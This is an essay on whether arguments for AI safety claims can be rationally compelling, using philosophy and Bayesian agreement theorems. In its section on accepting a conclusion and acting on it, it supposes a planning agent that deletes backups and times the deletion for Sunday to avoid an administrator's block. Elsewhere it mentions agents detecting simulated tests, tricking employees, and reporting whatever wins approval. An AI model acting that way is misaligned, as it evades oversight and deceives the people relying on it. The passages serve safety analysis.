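# Arguments about AI Safety That a Capable Reasoner Cannot Reject

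## What it means for an argument to be impossible to reject

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of its work ends in an argument. A developer argues that a system is safe enough to use, or a critic argues that it is not, and someone else has to decide whether to believe them. People with the same evidence often disagree about such arguments, which raises the question of whether an argument could be so good that anyone able to follow it would have to accept it. Mathematicians seem to have arguments like that. Philosophers have long disputed whether they have any, and the most careful work on what "have to accept" could mean comes from that dispute, which is about free will, God and knowledge rather than AI.

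The *arguer* puts forward an argument meant to bind the *reasoner*, who may be a person or an AI system. The *examiner* is a third party who checks whether the reasoner understood the argument.

Suppose a company is considering letting an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on its own, work on its computers. The arguer defends this *safety claim*: "this AI agent, given access to a company's servers, will not delete backups without approval during the next year." The denial is that the agent will delete a backup without approval at least once during the year. A single unapproved deletion would prove the denial, but the claim can't be proved until the full year has passed without one, and the company has to decide before the year begins.

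### Three senses of "cannot reject"

An argument is impossible to reject in the *causal* sense if hearing it produces belief, by whatever route. It is impossible to reject in the *rational* sense if a reasoner can reject the conclusion only by being irrational. It is impossible to reject in the *procedural* sense if a fixed checking procedure, such as a computer program that checks a proof line by line, accepts it regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

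The philosopher Robert Nozick made a well-known joke about the causal sense, which Schmidtz (2002) puts in context in *Robert Nozick*. Nozick complained that philosophers argue coercively, trying to force beliefs on people whether or not they want them. Yet the penalty for refusing is weak, since anyone willing to be called irrational can keep the old belief. Even someone with no possible answer left can sit in silence, smiling. So perhaps, Nozick suggested, philosophers need arguments that set up reverberations in the brain and kill anyone who refuses the conclusion.

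Suppose the company had an argument like that for its safety claim. Once everyone had heard it, every survivor would believe that the backups were safe. But an equally lethal argument for the opposite claim would convince every survivor that they were not, and the agent would behave the same way in both cases. Agreement produced this way is therefore not evidence about the agent. The same is true of agreement produced by gentler methods, such as flattering reasoners, wearing them down or, if they are AI systems, retraining them until they agree. Nozick preferred writing that guides readers and lets them stop wherever they are not ready to go further. That is an attractive way to do philosophy, but it doesn't give a verdict to a company that must grant or refuse access.

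The procedural sense gives a verdict that does not depend on anyone's mood, but a checker's acceptance of an argument is not the same as a reason to believe its conclusion. Bryan Frances gives this example in *The Knockdown Argument Paradox*: Taylor Swift is or is not human; hence 1 = 1 or 1 ≠ 1. The conclusion cannot be false, so the argument is valid, meaning that the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false. Because the premise is also obviously true, the argument is sound. A checker for classical logic would accept it, yet the premise gives nobody a reason to believe the conclusion. Frances concludes, while admitting that it sounds odd, that some perfectly sound arguments are not knockdown. A checker also judges only the formal statement it is given, and cannot tell whether that statement means the same as the English sentence about backups.

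### Ballantyne's four definitions

Ballantyne (2013) gives the fullest analysis of the rational sense in *Knockdown Arguments*. On this account, a knockdown argument rules out both disbelief in its conclusion and suspension of judgment about it. Ballantyne considers four definitions, labelled A to D, and rejects the first three.

Under Definition A, an argument is knockdown if and only if all the experts in its field accept the conclusion because of the premises. Peter van Inwagen, a metaphysician who thinks that philosophy has no such arguments, once relied on a similar standard. He had believed there was a conclusive argument for Church's Thesis, the claim that the functions a mechanical procedure can compute are the same as those that certain formal systems define. Then he learned that the mathematician László Kalmár doubted the thesis. Van Inwagen was unwilling to call Kalmár mad or irrational,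 so he went "back to zero".

Experts err, which is a problem for A. They may all accept a bad argument out of professional bias, even when outsiders can see its flaws. A single expert who has made a mistake, or who has never heard of the argument, would also be enough to disqualify a good one. If every engineer at an auditing firm signs off on the backup claim, their agreement is evidence about the argument, but it doesn't make the argument conclusive.

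Definition B therefore replaces agreement with a norm: an argument is knockdown if and only if anyone who understood it would be irrational not to accept its conclusion on the basis of its premises. Ballantyne offers the case of Claire as a counterexample. She understands a knockdown argument, but before accepting its conclusion she comes to believe, mistakenly but on excellent evidence, that she has eaten peyote by accident, a cactus that interferes with clear thinking. This gives her a *defeater*, a consideration that removes or weakens the support for a belief, in this case her belief that she has understood the argument. It is then reasonable for her not to accept the conclusion, even though she has understood the argument and it is as good as before.

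Definition C repairs this by covering only people who understand the argument *and* have no defeater for their belief that they understand it. But C lets in too many arguments. Suppose Wilson understands a weak argument, whose premises lend slight support to its conclusion. A few moments' thought would show him that the argument is inadequate, but he hasn't had that thought, and he has no reason to doubt the premises, the inference or the conclusion. If he rejects the argument anyway, he seems somewhat irrational. If everyone in his position would be irrational in the same way, C counts the weak argument as knockdown. For example, "The agent's developer has a good reputation, so the agent will leave the backups alone" could qualify.

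Ballantyne's remedy is to grade the offence. Wilson commits a misdemeanour; somebody who rejects a knockdown argument commits a felony. Hence definition D:

An argument is knockdown if and only if anyone who understood it, and had no good reason to doubt that they understood it, would be *strongly* irrational not to accept its conclusion on the basis of its premises.

D depends on degrees of irrationality, but Ballantyne sets aside the question of how to measure them, which leaves the definition imprecise. It is still the most usable definition available. It allows knockdown arguments to be deductive, like a proof, or inductive, like the case for continental drift. Biased people may understand a knockdown argument and still reject it, but the fault is then theirs. D covers only how rational thinkers would have to respond to the argument, so it leaves aside minds that reject everything.

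Under D, an argument binds only a reasoner who understands it. Van Inwagen holds that anyone who denies that the continents move either fails to appreciate what geologists could say or is "intellectually perverse". An arguer whose audience is unmoved can always give one of these two explanations, and a reasoner who dislikes the conclusion can always claim not to understand the argument. But the argument may never have been knockdown, and a refusal alone doesn't show which of the three explanations is right. Acceptance alone doesn't show much either, since a reasoner may agree to steps that went by too fast to follow. The examiner therefore has to test understanding, because otherwise nobody can tell whether D applies to the reasoner.

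Claire's predicament can also arise without peyote. A reasoner who faces a thousand-page argument about the backup system, and who knows how often people make mistakes in arguments of that length, has reason to doubt that they have understood it. Even if every step is correct, they may not be rationally required to accept the argument.

### Compelling arguments with false conclusions

D does not require the conclusion to be true. Ballantyne's example is the luminiferous ether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all space and carried light. The best physicists agreed that it existed, based on the most advanced science of the day. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, and what followed from it, led physicists to abandon the ether. Ballantyne says it is plausible that there were knockdown arguments for the ether before 1905 and that there are knockdown arguments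 against it now.

The example shows that whether an argument is knockdown depends on the available evidence. A physicist today can understand the old argument perfectly, be certain of having understood it, and rightly reject it. Read literally, D then implies that the argument was never knockdown, because D applies to *any* subject. So D needs a tacit reference to what people have reason to believe at a given time. For the backup claim, this means that an argument could deserve everyone's assent in January, and those who rationally accepted it could still be proved wrong when the agent deletes a backup in September. A reasoner who learns of a newly discovered flaw in the agent can also rationally reject an argument that they could not have rationally rejected the day before.

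Some epistemologists would deny that evidence can ever require one conclusion. According to a strong form of *permissiveness*, any body of evidence allows a person to rationally believe a proposition or rationally deny it. If that is right, there are no knockdown arguments. Two engineers could study identical test records, reach opposite conclusions about the backups, and both be rational. Roger White replies, as Ballantyne reports, that belief would then look arbitrary. If the evidence favours neither side, picking one is no better than flipping a coin, and a belief formed that way isn't rational. The dispute is open, but only the strong form threatens D. One can consistently hold that evidence permits either view in close cases but only one when it is overwhelming.

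### Van Inwagen's ideal debate

*Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2007) describes how van Inwagen arrives at his test for whether a philosophical argument succeeds. He starts with Nozick's lethal argument, which nobody could reject and survive, and dismisses that standard. He then considers a weaker one, that the argument would convert a committed opponent, but doubts that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could do that, however rational the opponent. He settles on a still weaker standard, that the argument would convince people who have not taken sides.

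Under the test Hu describes in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, an argument for a proposition succeeds if its proponent could use it, in ideal circumstances, to convince an audience of ideal agnostics while an ideal opponent raises objections. Everyone has the highest possible intelligence and logical skill, is intellectually honest, and has unlimited time and patience. The audience starts out neutral but shares the common beliefs of its time and culture. Some of those beliefs may be false, so an argument can pass this test, too, and have a false conclusion.

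The opponent is the valuable part of the design, and proposals for debate between AI systems also include one. An arguer shows less by presenting test records to a friendly board than by presenting them while a capable critic points out everything the tests left out.

Hu reconstructs an objection to this idealisation from McGrath and Kelly (2017), who examine the test in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* If ideal agnostics believe everything that follows from what they know, then a clearly valid argument from well-known premises cannot convert them, because they believed its conclusion before the debate began. The best possible arguments would therefore fail the test. Hu answers that logical skill lets people see what follows from propositions they consider together, but doesn't guarantee that they have ever considered them together. Someone may know that flowers are the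 reproductive structures of plants and that people send flowers to graves without ever having combined the two thoughts. This seems a good reply, and it fits safety arguments well. An engineer may know both the agent's permissions and the layout of the backup system without having noticed what they jointly imply.

Van Inwagen believes that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis succeeds. He reasons that if one did, philosophers would probably have converged on its conclusion, and they haven't. David Lewis held much the same view: "Philosophical theories are never refuted conclusively." He allowed that Gödel and Gettier might be exceptions. In a letter quoted in *David Lewis's Place in the History of Late Analytic Philosophy*, Lewis explained that in philosophy "it's too easy to force a draw".

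In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) reports a 2009 survey that asked professional philosophers thirty questions. On 23 of them, the most popular answer had less than 60% support. The survey shows that philosophers disagree, but what that proves is less clear. Chalmers points out that human philosophers are too far from ideal for their disagreements to show how an ideal audience would answer. Ballantyne adds that philosophical arguments are easy to misunderstand, so good ones might exist without producing agreement. Fischer and Tognazzini find it puzzling that van Inwagen rejects two tests because every philosophical argument fails them, then adopts a third that every philosophical argument also fails. They would count an argument as at least partly successful if it made a neutral listener more inclined to accept the conclusion.

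Ballantyne has another argument against the pessimists. Van Inwagen grants that other fields have established facts, for instance that the earth rotates. But if the earth rotates, there is motion, a philosophical thesis that followers of Zeno have denied. Similarly, the pianist Oscar Peterson's birth in 1925 entails that the world did not come into existence five minutes ago. So whoever accepts knockdown arguments in astronomy and history seems to get some in philosophy without further argument. Keller (2015), in *On Knockdown Arguments*, replies that an argument may be knockdown in its home field and beg the question elsewhere. An astronomer may take for granted that the senses are roughly reliable, but an astronomer who cites data against somebody who doubts this is assuming the point at issue. Keller's objection looks right to the extent that the doubter's question is seriously open, and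 with AI agents it often is.

### Which kind of thesis a safety claim resembles

A claim about one agent and one year concerns a particular machine, has an end date, and can eventually be checked against the server logs. In those respects it resembles claims in geology and astronomy, and has little in common with the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism. But the company needs the answer before the logs exist, so the argument must be an inference from present evidence to future behaviour.

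In explaining why philosophical arguments stall, Chalmers calls an argument *decisive* if it uses only premises and inferences that the relevant community regards as undeniable, or as deniable only by giving up a great deal. Mathematics and the natural sciences have many such arguments for strong conclusions. Philosophers can borrow the results, but they need a further premise to get from those results to a philosophical conclusion, and an opponent can usually deny that premise without much embarrassment.

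One argument for the backup claim has two premises: the agent went through ten thousand simulated tasks without deleting a backup, and it will behave on the live servers as it did in the simulations. Nobody disputes the first premise. The second is the bridge, and a critic can easily reject it, because the live work may differ or the agent may have recognised that the tasks were simulated. To a reasoner with that worry, the argument begs the question in just Keller's way. Another argument for the claim is that the backup system rejects every deletion command that lacks a code, and that only two employees hold the code. This argument also needs bridges: the software has to work as designed, there must be no other route to the disks, and the agent must be unable to trick an employee into handing over the code. Engineers can check the first two in ways that make them hard to deny, but the third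 is much easier to doubt. Both arguments have the same conclusion, so whether a safety claim is more like geology or more like metaphysics depends largely on the premises used to support it. Sweeping claims, such as that no system more capable than humans can be kept safe, need more bridges.

Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, notes that van Inwagen never says what standard of support the ideal audience applies. The audience might require the conclusion to be more likely true than not, substantially more likely true than not, or beyond reasonable doubt. Hanna leans towards the two milder standards for philosophy, and observes that criminal juries need the strict one because their verdict also decides whether to hold a person criminally liable. A company choosing whether to hand over its servers needs a standard closer to the jury's. A 51% chance that the backups survive would meet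 the mildest standard, but no sensible administrator would accept it. The arguer can include the uncertainty in the claim by saying that the probability of an unapproved deletion is below one in a thousand, but then the reasoner may ask for strong support for that number.

We also cannot consult an ideal audience. Chalmers describes a more modest test, which an argument passes if it would persuade all *competent* agnostics, people who meet a high standard of rationality that many actual humans reach. He thinks most philosophical arguments for positive conclusions probably fail even this test. Philosophers do converge on negative results, however. Gettier convinced nearly all of them that knowledge is not simply justified true belief, using only a counterexample. A counterexample can defeat a safety argument in the same way. If a recording showed the agent deleting a backup in a faithful copy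 of the company's servers, almost any competent listener would reject the argument from ten thousand clean simulations. The recording would not prove that argument's conclusion false, since the conditions that led to the deletion might not arise on the live servers before the year is out.

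## Which reasoners an argument can bind

Under Ballantyne's definition, a knockdown argument binds only reasoners who understand it, but the definition doesn't specify who those reasoners are. If they include every possible mind, almost no argument binds them all. At the other extreme, theorems show that perfectly rational agents who start from the same assumptions and trust each other's reports cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. The people and AI systems that judge safety claims fall between these extremes.

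### All possible minds

Lewis Carroll, who was a logician as well as the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, wrote a short dialogue about a reader who grants the premises of a proof and will not draw the conclusion. Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes two steps from Euclid's first proposition, which run roughly as follows:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

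(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

(Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept that if they are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, the missing conditional: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, provided that Achilles writes it down, but he can accept all three premises and still doubt that Z follows from them. So Achilles needs D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D as well, and then wants E. Some months later Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

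The same thing could happen with the backups. A reasoner could grant that the backup system rejects every deletion command without a code, and that the AI agent's commands will never contain a code, but refuse to conclude that the system will reject the agent's deletion commands. Adding "if the first two statements are true, so is the third" wouldn't help, because the reasoner could accept that too and still not draw the conclusion. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), introducing a collection of papers on the dialogue, report that more than 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted resolution, and that many scholars doubt Carroll had a specific purpose in writing it. On one common reading, a rule of inference is something a reasoner does with premises, not a further premise, so adding premises can't replace it. A proof-checking program avoids the regress because its programmers built the rules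 into the code.

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the point from logic to minds in general. He argues that even if we consider only minds that a trillion bits can specify, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This suggests that for any argument, however convincing, some possible mind doesn't accept it. But the count alone proves little, because some generalizations have no exceptions however many cases there are, and a believer in universal arguments can reply that "every mind accepts this argument" is one of them.

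Yudkowsky's second argument is better because it shows how to build a mind that rejects a given argument. A mind is a physical system, so its assent to an argument is a physical event, such as a transistor putting out +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical system with a trapdoor under that transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts. The second system hears the same argument and rejects it, without breaking any law of physics. An argument that convinced every mind would have to stop the grey man, and nothing in the system can do that. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds". Stripping away all of a mind's assumptions would not produce a neutral judge either, because what remained would be as unable to judge arguments as a rock.

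The same reasoning applies to arguments on any subject. Yudkowsky was mostly concerned with moral arguments, but a grey man can also reject the proof that there are infinitely many primes, or the evidence for the age of the earth. This should make the result less alarming, though it sometimes shocks people who believe that mathematics has universally compelling arguments. There are infinitely many primes whatever the modified machine outputs, and a safety claim likewise doesn't become a matter of taste just because some possible mind would reject every argument for it.

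One can object that nobody meant to include minds that cannot function in a moderately complex environment. Such minds include the Tortoise and a mind that expects the future to be the opposite of the past. Another example is a creature that wants to live, believes a drink will kill it, and concludes that it should therefore drink. Excluding them seems reasonable, since companies do not choose their auditors at random from all possible minds.

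Limiting the argument to functional minds still includes some stubborn reasoners. A mind can function well in general and still be immovable on one question, especially if it benefits from holding its position. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on launching an agent in March may have good judgment in general but misjudge whether the agent is ready. The limit also becomes circular if the arguer counts a mind as functional only when it accepts the argument. To avoid this, the arguer has to identify functional minds by some other test, such as how often they reach true conclusions on a wide range of subjects, and only then find out whether they accept the argument.

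### Accepting a conclusion and acting on it

A reasoner may accept that an act is unsafe and still do it. For example, a simple planning program might have one part that predicts the outcome of each available action and another that ranks those outcomes. The program takes the action with the best-ranked outcome. An argument that deleting the backups would ruin the company can improve the program's predictions. But if the ranking depends only on free disk space, the program will delete the backups even though it correctly predicts the ruin. The argument may even help the program avoid being stopped, because if the program learns that an administrator would block the deletion on a weekday, it can wait until Sunday.

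Yudkowsky warns against hoping that any sufficiently advanced AI system would discover and obey some moral principle, so that nobody needs to program it in. The *orthogonality thesis* is the more general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers dispute part of this, holding that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive not to do it. Whether or not their view is right, it doesn't help much here, because a system can predict that a command will destroy the backups without making a moral judgement. It could also learn to predict which acts people condemn without sharing their aversion to those acts.

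Developers try to build AI systems that respond to reasons, so the resulting systems are not a random sample of possible minds. But if such a system stops when shown that an act is unsafe, its motive for stopping came from training, and the argument only established the danger. People also need a motive that the argument doesn't supply. A board may accept that an agent is dangerous and still launch it because a competitor is about to launch a worse one. An argument can therefore bind a reasoner's beliefs without binding its conduct, unless the fact it establishes bears on something the reasoner already wants.

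### Reasoners who follow Bayes' rule

Much of the theory of disagreement concerns a narrower class of reasoners. A *Bayesian* reasoner gives every claim a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in. The probability before the evidence is the *prior*, and the probability afterwards is the *posterior*. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

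posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose one engineer thinks the probability that the agent is unsafe is 0.5, and another thinks it is 0.001. A test then finds behaviour that both consider 100 times more likely from an unsafe agent than from a safe one. The first engineer's odds rise from 1 to 100, a probability of about 0.99. The second engineer's odds rise from 1/999 to 100/999, a probability of about 0.09. Both have the same evidence, agree on how strong it is, and calculate correctly, yet the first is now nearly certain that the agent is unsafe and the second thinks it is probably safe.

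The second engineer will reach 0.95 only if the odds rise to 19 to 1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 19 × 999, or about 19,000. A second finding as strong as the first would bring this engineer to 0.91, and a third to 0.999. But each finding has to be independent, meaning that it would be equally strong evidence to someone who had already seen the others, so running the same test three times usually won't be enough.

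Full agreement may not be necessary either. If the company's rule is to refuse access whenever the probability that the agent is unsafe exceeds 1%, then even the second engineer should vote to refuse after the first finding. A likelihood ratio of about 10 would have been enough. Someone arguing for approval needs stronger evidence. Lowering the first engineer's probability from 0.5 to 0.001, where the second engineer began, takes evidence 999 times more likely to come from a safe agent than from an unsafe one.

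The engineers at least agreed on how strong the evidence was, which Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee. Yudkowsky gives the example of a barrel from which someone has drawn four red balls and one white. A reasoner who follows Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the count of each colour, gives the next ball a 5/7 probability of being red. Another reasoner, whose initial beliefs about the barrel make red draws a reason to expect white, can follow Bayes' rule just as faithfully and arrive at 2/7.

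Some priors also make learning impossible. Suppose an engineer is certain that each task carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an unapproved deletion, independently of all other tasks. The agent then completes ten thousand simulated tasks without deleting anything. By the engineer's own assumptions, the chance of such a clean record was about 1 in 22,000. But the engineer's forecast for the next task is still 1 in 1,000, because no record can change a rate the engineer was certain of. A probability of exactly zero cannot change either, because zero odds multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still zero.

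### Whether both engineers can be rational

According to the *uniqueness thesis*, a body of evidence permits at most one rational attitude to any given claim. *Permissivists* deny this. If the engineers had the same evidence from the start, the uniqueness thesis implies that at least one of the priors, 0.5 or 0.001, was irrational, though the engineers might not be able to tell which. For a permissivist, both priors may have been reasonable, and if so, both posteriors may be too.

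The economist John Harsanyi took a position close to uniqueness. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) reports his view that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so any difference in their probabilities must come from a difference in their information. If that is right, the engineers should stop arguing about the agent and look for an experience that only one of them has had.

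In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) takes this idea seriously before rejecting it. He imagines tracing a difference of opinion back through differences in experience, such as careers, friends and kindergarten teachers, until perhaps only genes are left. It is then hard to say why people should trust an opinion they would not hold if their genes were different. But if there is one correct prior, something has to determine what it is. One proposal gives higher probability to sequences of experience that shorter computer programs could generate. Program length, however, depends on the programming language, which somebody has to choose, and that choice largely determines the probabilities of events that are about equally complex.

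Aaronson concludes that models of disagreement should not start from a common prior, and suggests that people's priors are part of what makes them who they are. In Shakespeare's play, Julius Caesar gives a low probability to being killed on the Ides of March, and Aaronson explains that somebody who gave it a high probability would not have been Caesar. This explanation is appealing for Caesar, but it is a poor model for an auditor. Aaronson still thinks some priors are more rational than others, because almost any belief can be justified by some prior, and if all priors were equally rational, the word "rational" would mean nothing.

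On an intermediate view, reasonable people may start from different priors, but only within limits. It is then possible to calculate how strong an argument has to be. If the lowest reasonable prior for a claim is *p*, and the arguer wants everyone reasonable to end with a probability of at least *t*, the likelihood ratio has to be at least

[*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *p*) / *p*].

With *p* at 0.001 and *t* at 0.95, the formula gives the 19,000 in the example. It assumes that everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio. It also needs a value for *p*, the lowest reasonable prior for the claim that a new kind of AI agent is unsafe, and there is no agreed way to find that value.

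### Different priors, the same evidence

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under certain conditions, the difference between two reasoners' priors eventually stops mattering if they keep watching the same events. Put simply, the main condition is that the reasoners must agree on what events are possible (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*).

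QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives the exact statement. Let *P* and *Q* be two reasoners' probabilities over all infinite sequences of observations. Suppose that every event with probability zero under *P* also has probability zero under *Q*, a condition called *absolute continuity* of *Q* with respect to *P*. If both reasoners see the same observations and update by Bayes' rule, then, with probability one according to *Q*, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the whole future shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. Both reasoners can be certain of this in advance only if the condition holds in both directions.

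The lecture illustrates the process with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time in a simulation. A sceptic starts with a probability of 1/9 that the next toss will be heads, and an optimist starts with 8/9. Neither rules out any bias strictly between never and always landing heads. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. But the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. An event on which they might still differ this much is the long-run share of heads being above a certain figure. The largest difference shrinks roughly as 5.85 divided by the square root of the number of tosses, so it would take about 340,000 tosses to bring it down to 0.01. (Strictly, because the coin's bias is fixed, convergence here follows from a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.)

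Merging can also fail completely. Suppose one engineer is certain that the agent deletes a backup in one task out of 1,000, and another is certain that it does so in one out of a million, with each task independent of the rest. Both consider any finite test record possible, but each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other considers certain. Their opinions therefore never merge, however much data they share.

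If the two reasoners observe only simulated tasks, the theorem leads them towards agreement about future simulated tasks, but not about the live servers in the backup claim. To reach agreement about those, they would also have to observe live work, which they can't do until the company has granted access. The theorem also sets no limit on how long agreement takes, so they may still disagree when the year covered by the claim ends.

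### The same prior, different evidence

Robert Aumann's agreement theorem deals with the opposite case, in which two reasoners start with the same prior but learn different things. Their posteriors for an event are *common knowledge* if each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if their posteriors are common knowledge, then they are equal, even if neither reasoner knows what evidence the other has.

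The proof starts with the set of all situations that their common knowledge leaves open. The first person's possible states of information divide this set into separate pieces. Since the first person's posterior is common knowledge, it is the same in every piece, so it equals the probability of the event over the whole set. The second person's information divides the set differently, but the same reasoning applies, so the two posteriors are equal.

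Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In one of Aumann's examples, four situations, a, b, c and d, are equally likely, and two people assess the probability that the true one is a or d. It is in fact a. The first person knows only that it is a or b, so the probability is 1/2. The second knows only that it is a, b or c, and gets 1/3. Each can work out the other's number. But the second person can't rule out c, and in situation c the first would know only that it was c or d, and so would not know the second's number. The second person therefore doesn't know that the first knows the second's number, and this gap lets the disagreement persist.

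Aumann also describes how people might reach agreement by telling each other their probabilities. Suppose two people consider every bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and the other sees tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Now suppose that each has seen four tosses, with three heads and a tail for one person and three tails and a head for the other, but neither knows how many tosses the other has seen. They again announce 2/3 and 1/3, but these numbers could have come from one toss or from several, so they have to keep announcing and revising their probabilities until they match.

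Aaronson answered the open question of how long reaching agreement could take. Two reasoners with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability. Let ε be the difference they will tolerate, and δ the chance, under their shared prior, that they still differ by more. They reach this degree of agreement after at most 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of how much either of them knows. For example, 64 messages are enough to bring them within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4.

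This bound comes from tracking the average square of the estimates. As long as the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises that average by more than δε². An estimate between 0 and 1 has a square of at most 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. If the reasoners say only "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what a listener with no private information would expect, the bound is larger only by a constant factor. For a lower bound, Aaronson proved only that some cases require on the order of log(1/ε) bits.

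Agreement of this kind can still leave the reasoners ignorant. Suppose Ann knows which of two versions of the agent the company has installed, and Bob knows which version has a dangerous flaw. All four combinations are equally likely. Ann and Bob each assign probability 1/2 to the installed agent being flawed, so they agree, and they learn nothing from announcing their numbers. If they had told each other what they knew, both would have known whether the installed agent was flawed. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes agreement from reaching the belief that the parties would have held if they had shared all their information. A safety board whose members compare verdicts but not reasons could also agree while missing what they would have learned by sharing their information.

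The theorem also has assumptions that Aumann's short statement leaves out. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four things that must be common knowledge: which prior the people share, that each of them updates it by the standard rule, that whoever knows something knows that they know it, and that everyone updates only on true propositions. Lederman shows that weakening any one of these assumptions in plausible ways lets people with common priors disagree.

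### Agreement on many objectives

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi (2026) drops the assumption of a common prior and asks how much communication is then needed to reach agreement. Nayebi treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, as a problem of reaching agreement. *N* agents, some human and some artificial, must agree on *M* objectives. For every objective, every pair of agents must come to expect scores that differ by at most a small amount ε, except with a small probability δ. *D* is the number of distinct states of the world on which an objective's score may depend, and ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are and is zero when they share one.

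Nayebi proved these lower bounds on the number of bits the agents must exchange in the worst case, leaving out constant factors:

| Method of communication | Bits needed, at least on the order of |
|---|---|
| Any method | *MN*² log(1/ε) |
| Methods that leave the agents' beliefs closer together than their priors were | *MN*²(ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Methods in which the agents first construct a common prior through a particular set of equations, and no single bit changes the likelihoods by more than a fixed factor | *MN*²(*D*ν + log(1/ε)) |

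The third bound also requires the agents' initial knowledge to have a particular structure. All three bounds hold for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values in AI systems is intractable, but this depends on *M* being enormous, as it would be with a separate objective for every state of the world. For a single safety claim and two reasoners who want to agree to within 0.01, the first, general bound is only about 27 bits before the constant factor. That is less than a short sentence, so this bound is no obstacle to agreement about the backups. The third bound can be an obstacle. A hundred yes-or-no facts about the servers allow about 10³⁰ states, and if the priors are 0.1 apart, the bound for two agents is about 5 × 10²⁹ bits. But this bound applies only to one family of methods, on the hardest problems in the class, so it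 doesn't show that two engineers with an ordinary disagreement will need to exchange nearly that much.

Nayebi also proved that such agents can always reach agreement, using on the order of *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. In the first phase, the agents exchange messages until their remaining uncertainty is compatible with a common prior. The extended version of the paper (2025) shows that this takes at most about *ND* steps in which some agent learns to distinguish states it previously could not. Each step needs up to about *N* messages, and there are *M* objectives, so the first term is *MN*²*D*. The agents then use Aaronson's method, which accounts for the second term.

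Limits on computing power make agreement much harder. In one of Nayebi's examples, two agents already share a prior, have one objective, and tolerate a difference of 1/2, but they must also imitate ideal Bayesians well enough that an observer could seldom tell them apart. This takes about 10 raised to the power 10¹³ basic operations, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. That figure is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't rule out a much faster one.

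Another of Nayebi's results, which is easier to apply, concerns rare events. If two priors differ only about something that happens with probability ν, agents who learn by drawing samples need on the order of 1/ν samples to notice the difference. Suppose the agent deletes backups only after a one-in-a-million combination of commands. Two reasoners whose priors differ only about this behavior may then need about a million random tests to notice the difference. Nayebi therefore argues that testers should concentrate on the states where failure would do the most harm instead of trying to cover all states evenly. However, Nayebi's theorems are about agreement on expected scores, and agents can agree on a wrong score, so none of the theorems shows that an argument for a safety claim is correct.

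### How real reasoners differ from the models

Shared priors are the least realistic assumption. Aaronson gives the example of five-year-olds at Sunday school, whose lessons set their priors over religions rather than giving them evidence to update a common prior. Training does something similar to an AI system. Two copies of the same model probably come closer to sharing a prior than any two people do, but they are also likely to share blind spots, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two reasoners with different histories.

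The theorems also require reasoners to respond to each other in ways that people rarely do. In another of Aaronson's examples, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and Alice gives them 90%. If both are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, then once Alice has told Bob her figure, she should expect his next estimate to be, on average, 90%. Few people who have argued about politics or the risks of AI would find this familiar. One explanation, from Aumann, is that even people who respect each other's abilities may suspect each other of systematic bias, and so have a reason to discount what they hear.

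They may also suspect each other of lying. A developer profits if the board believes the agent is safe, and an AI system trained to win approval may report whatever wins it. The board could check the developer's forecasts against events, but a developer with an incentive to game the test is harder to catch. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) presents a model in which data can expose a bad opinion from such a forecaster only where the data would bring Bayesian observers to a consensus, a condition that isn't needed when forecasters have no incentive to game the test.

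The last difference is that a proof can't change an ideal Bayesian's mind. Like the agnostics in McGrath and Kelly's objection to van Inwagen's test, an ideal Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. Only a limited reasoner can learn from a proof, but it can also make mistakes in following one.

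## Machine-checked proofs of safety

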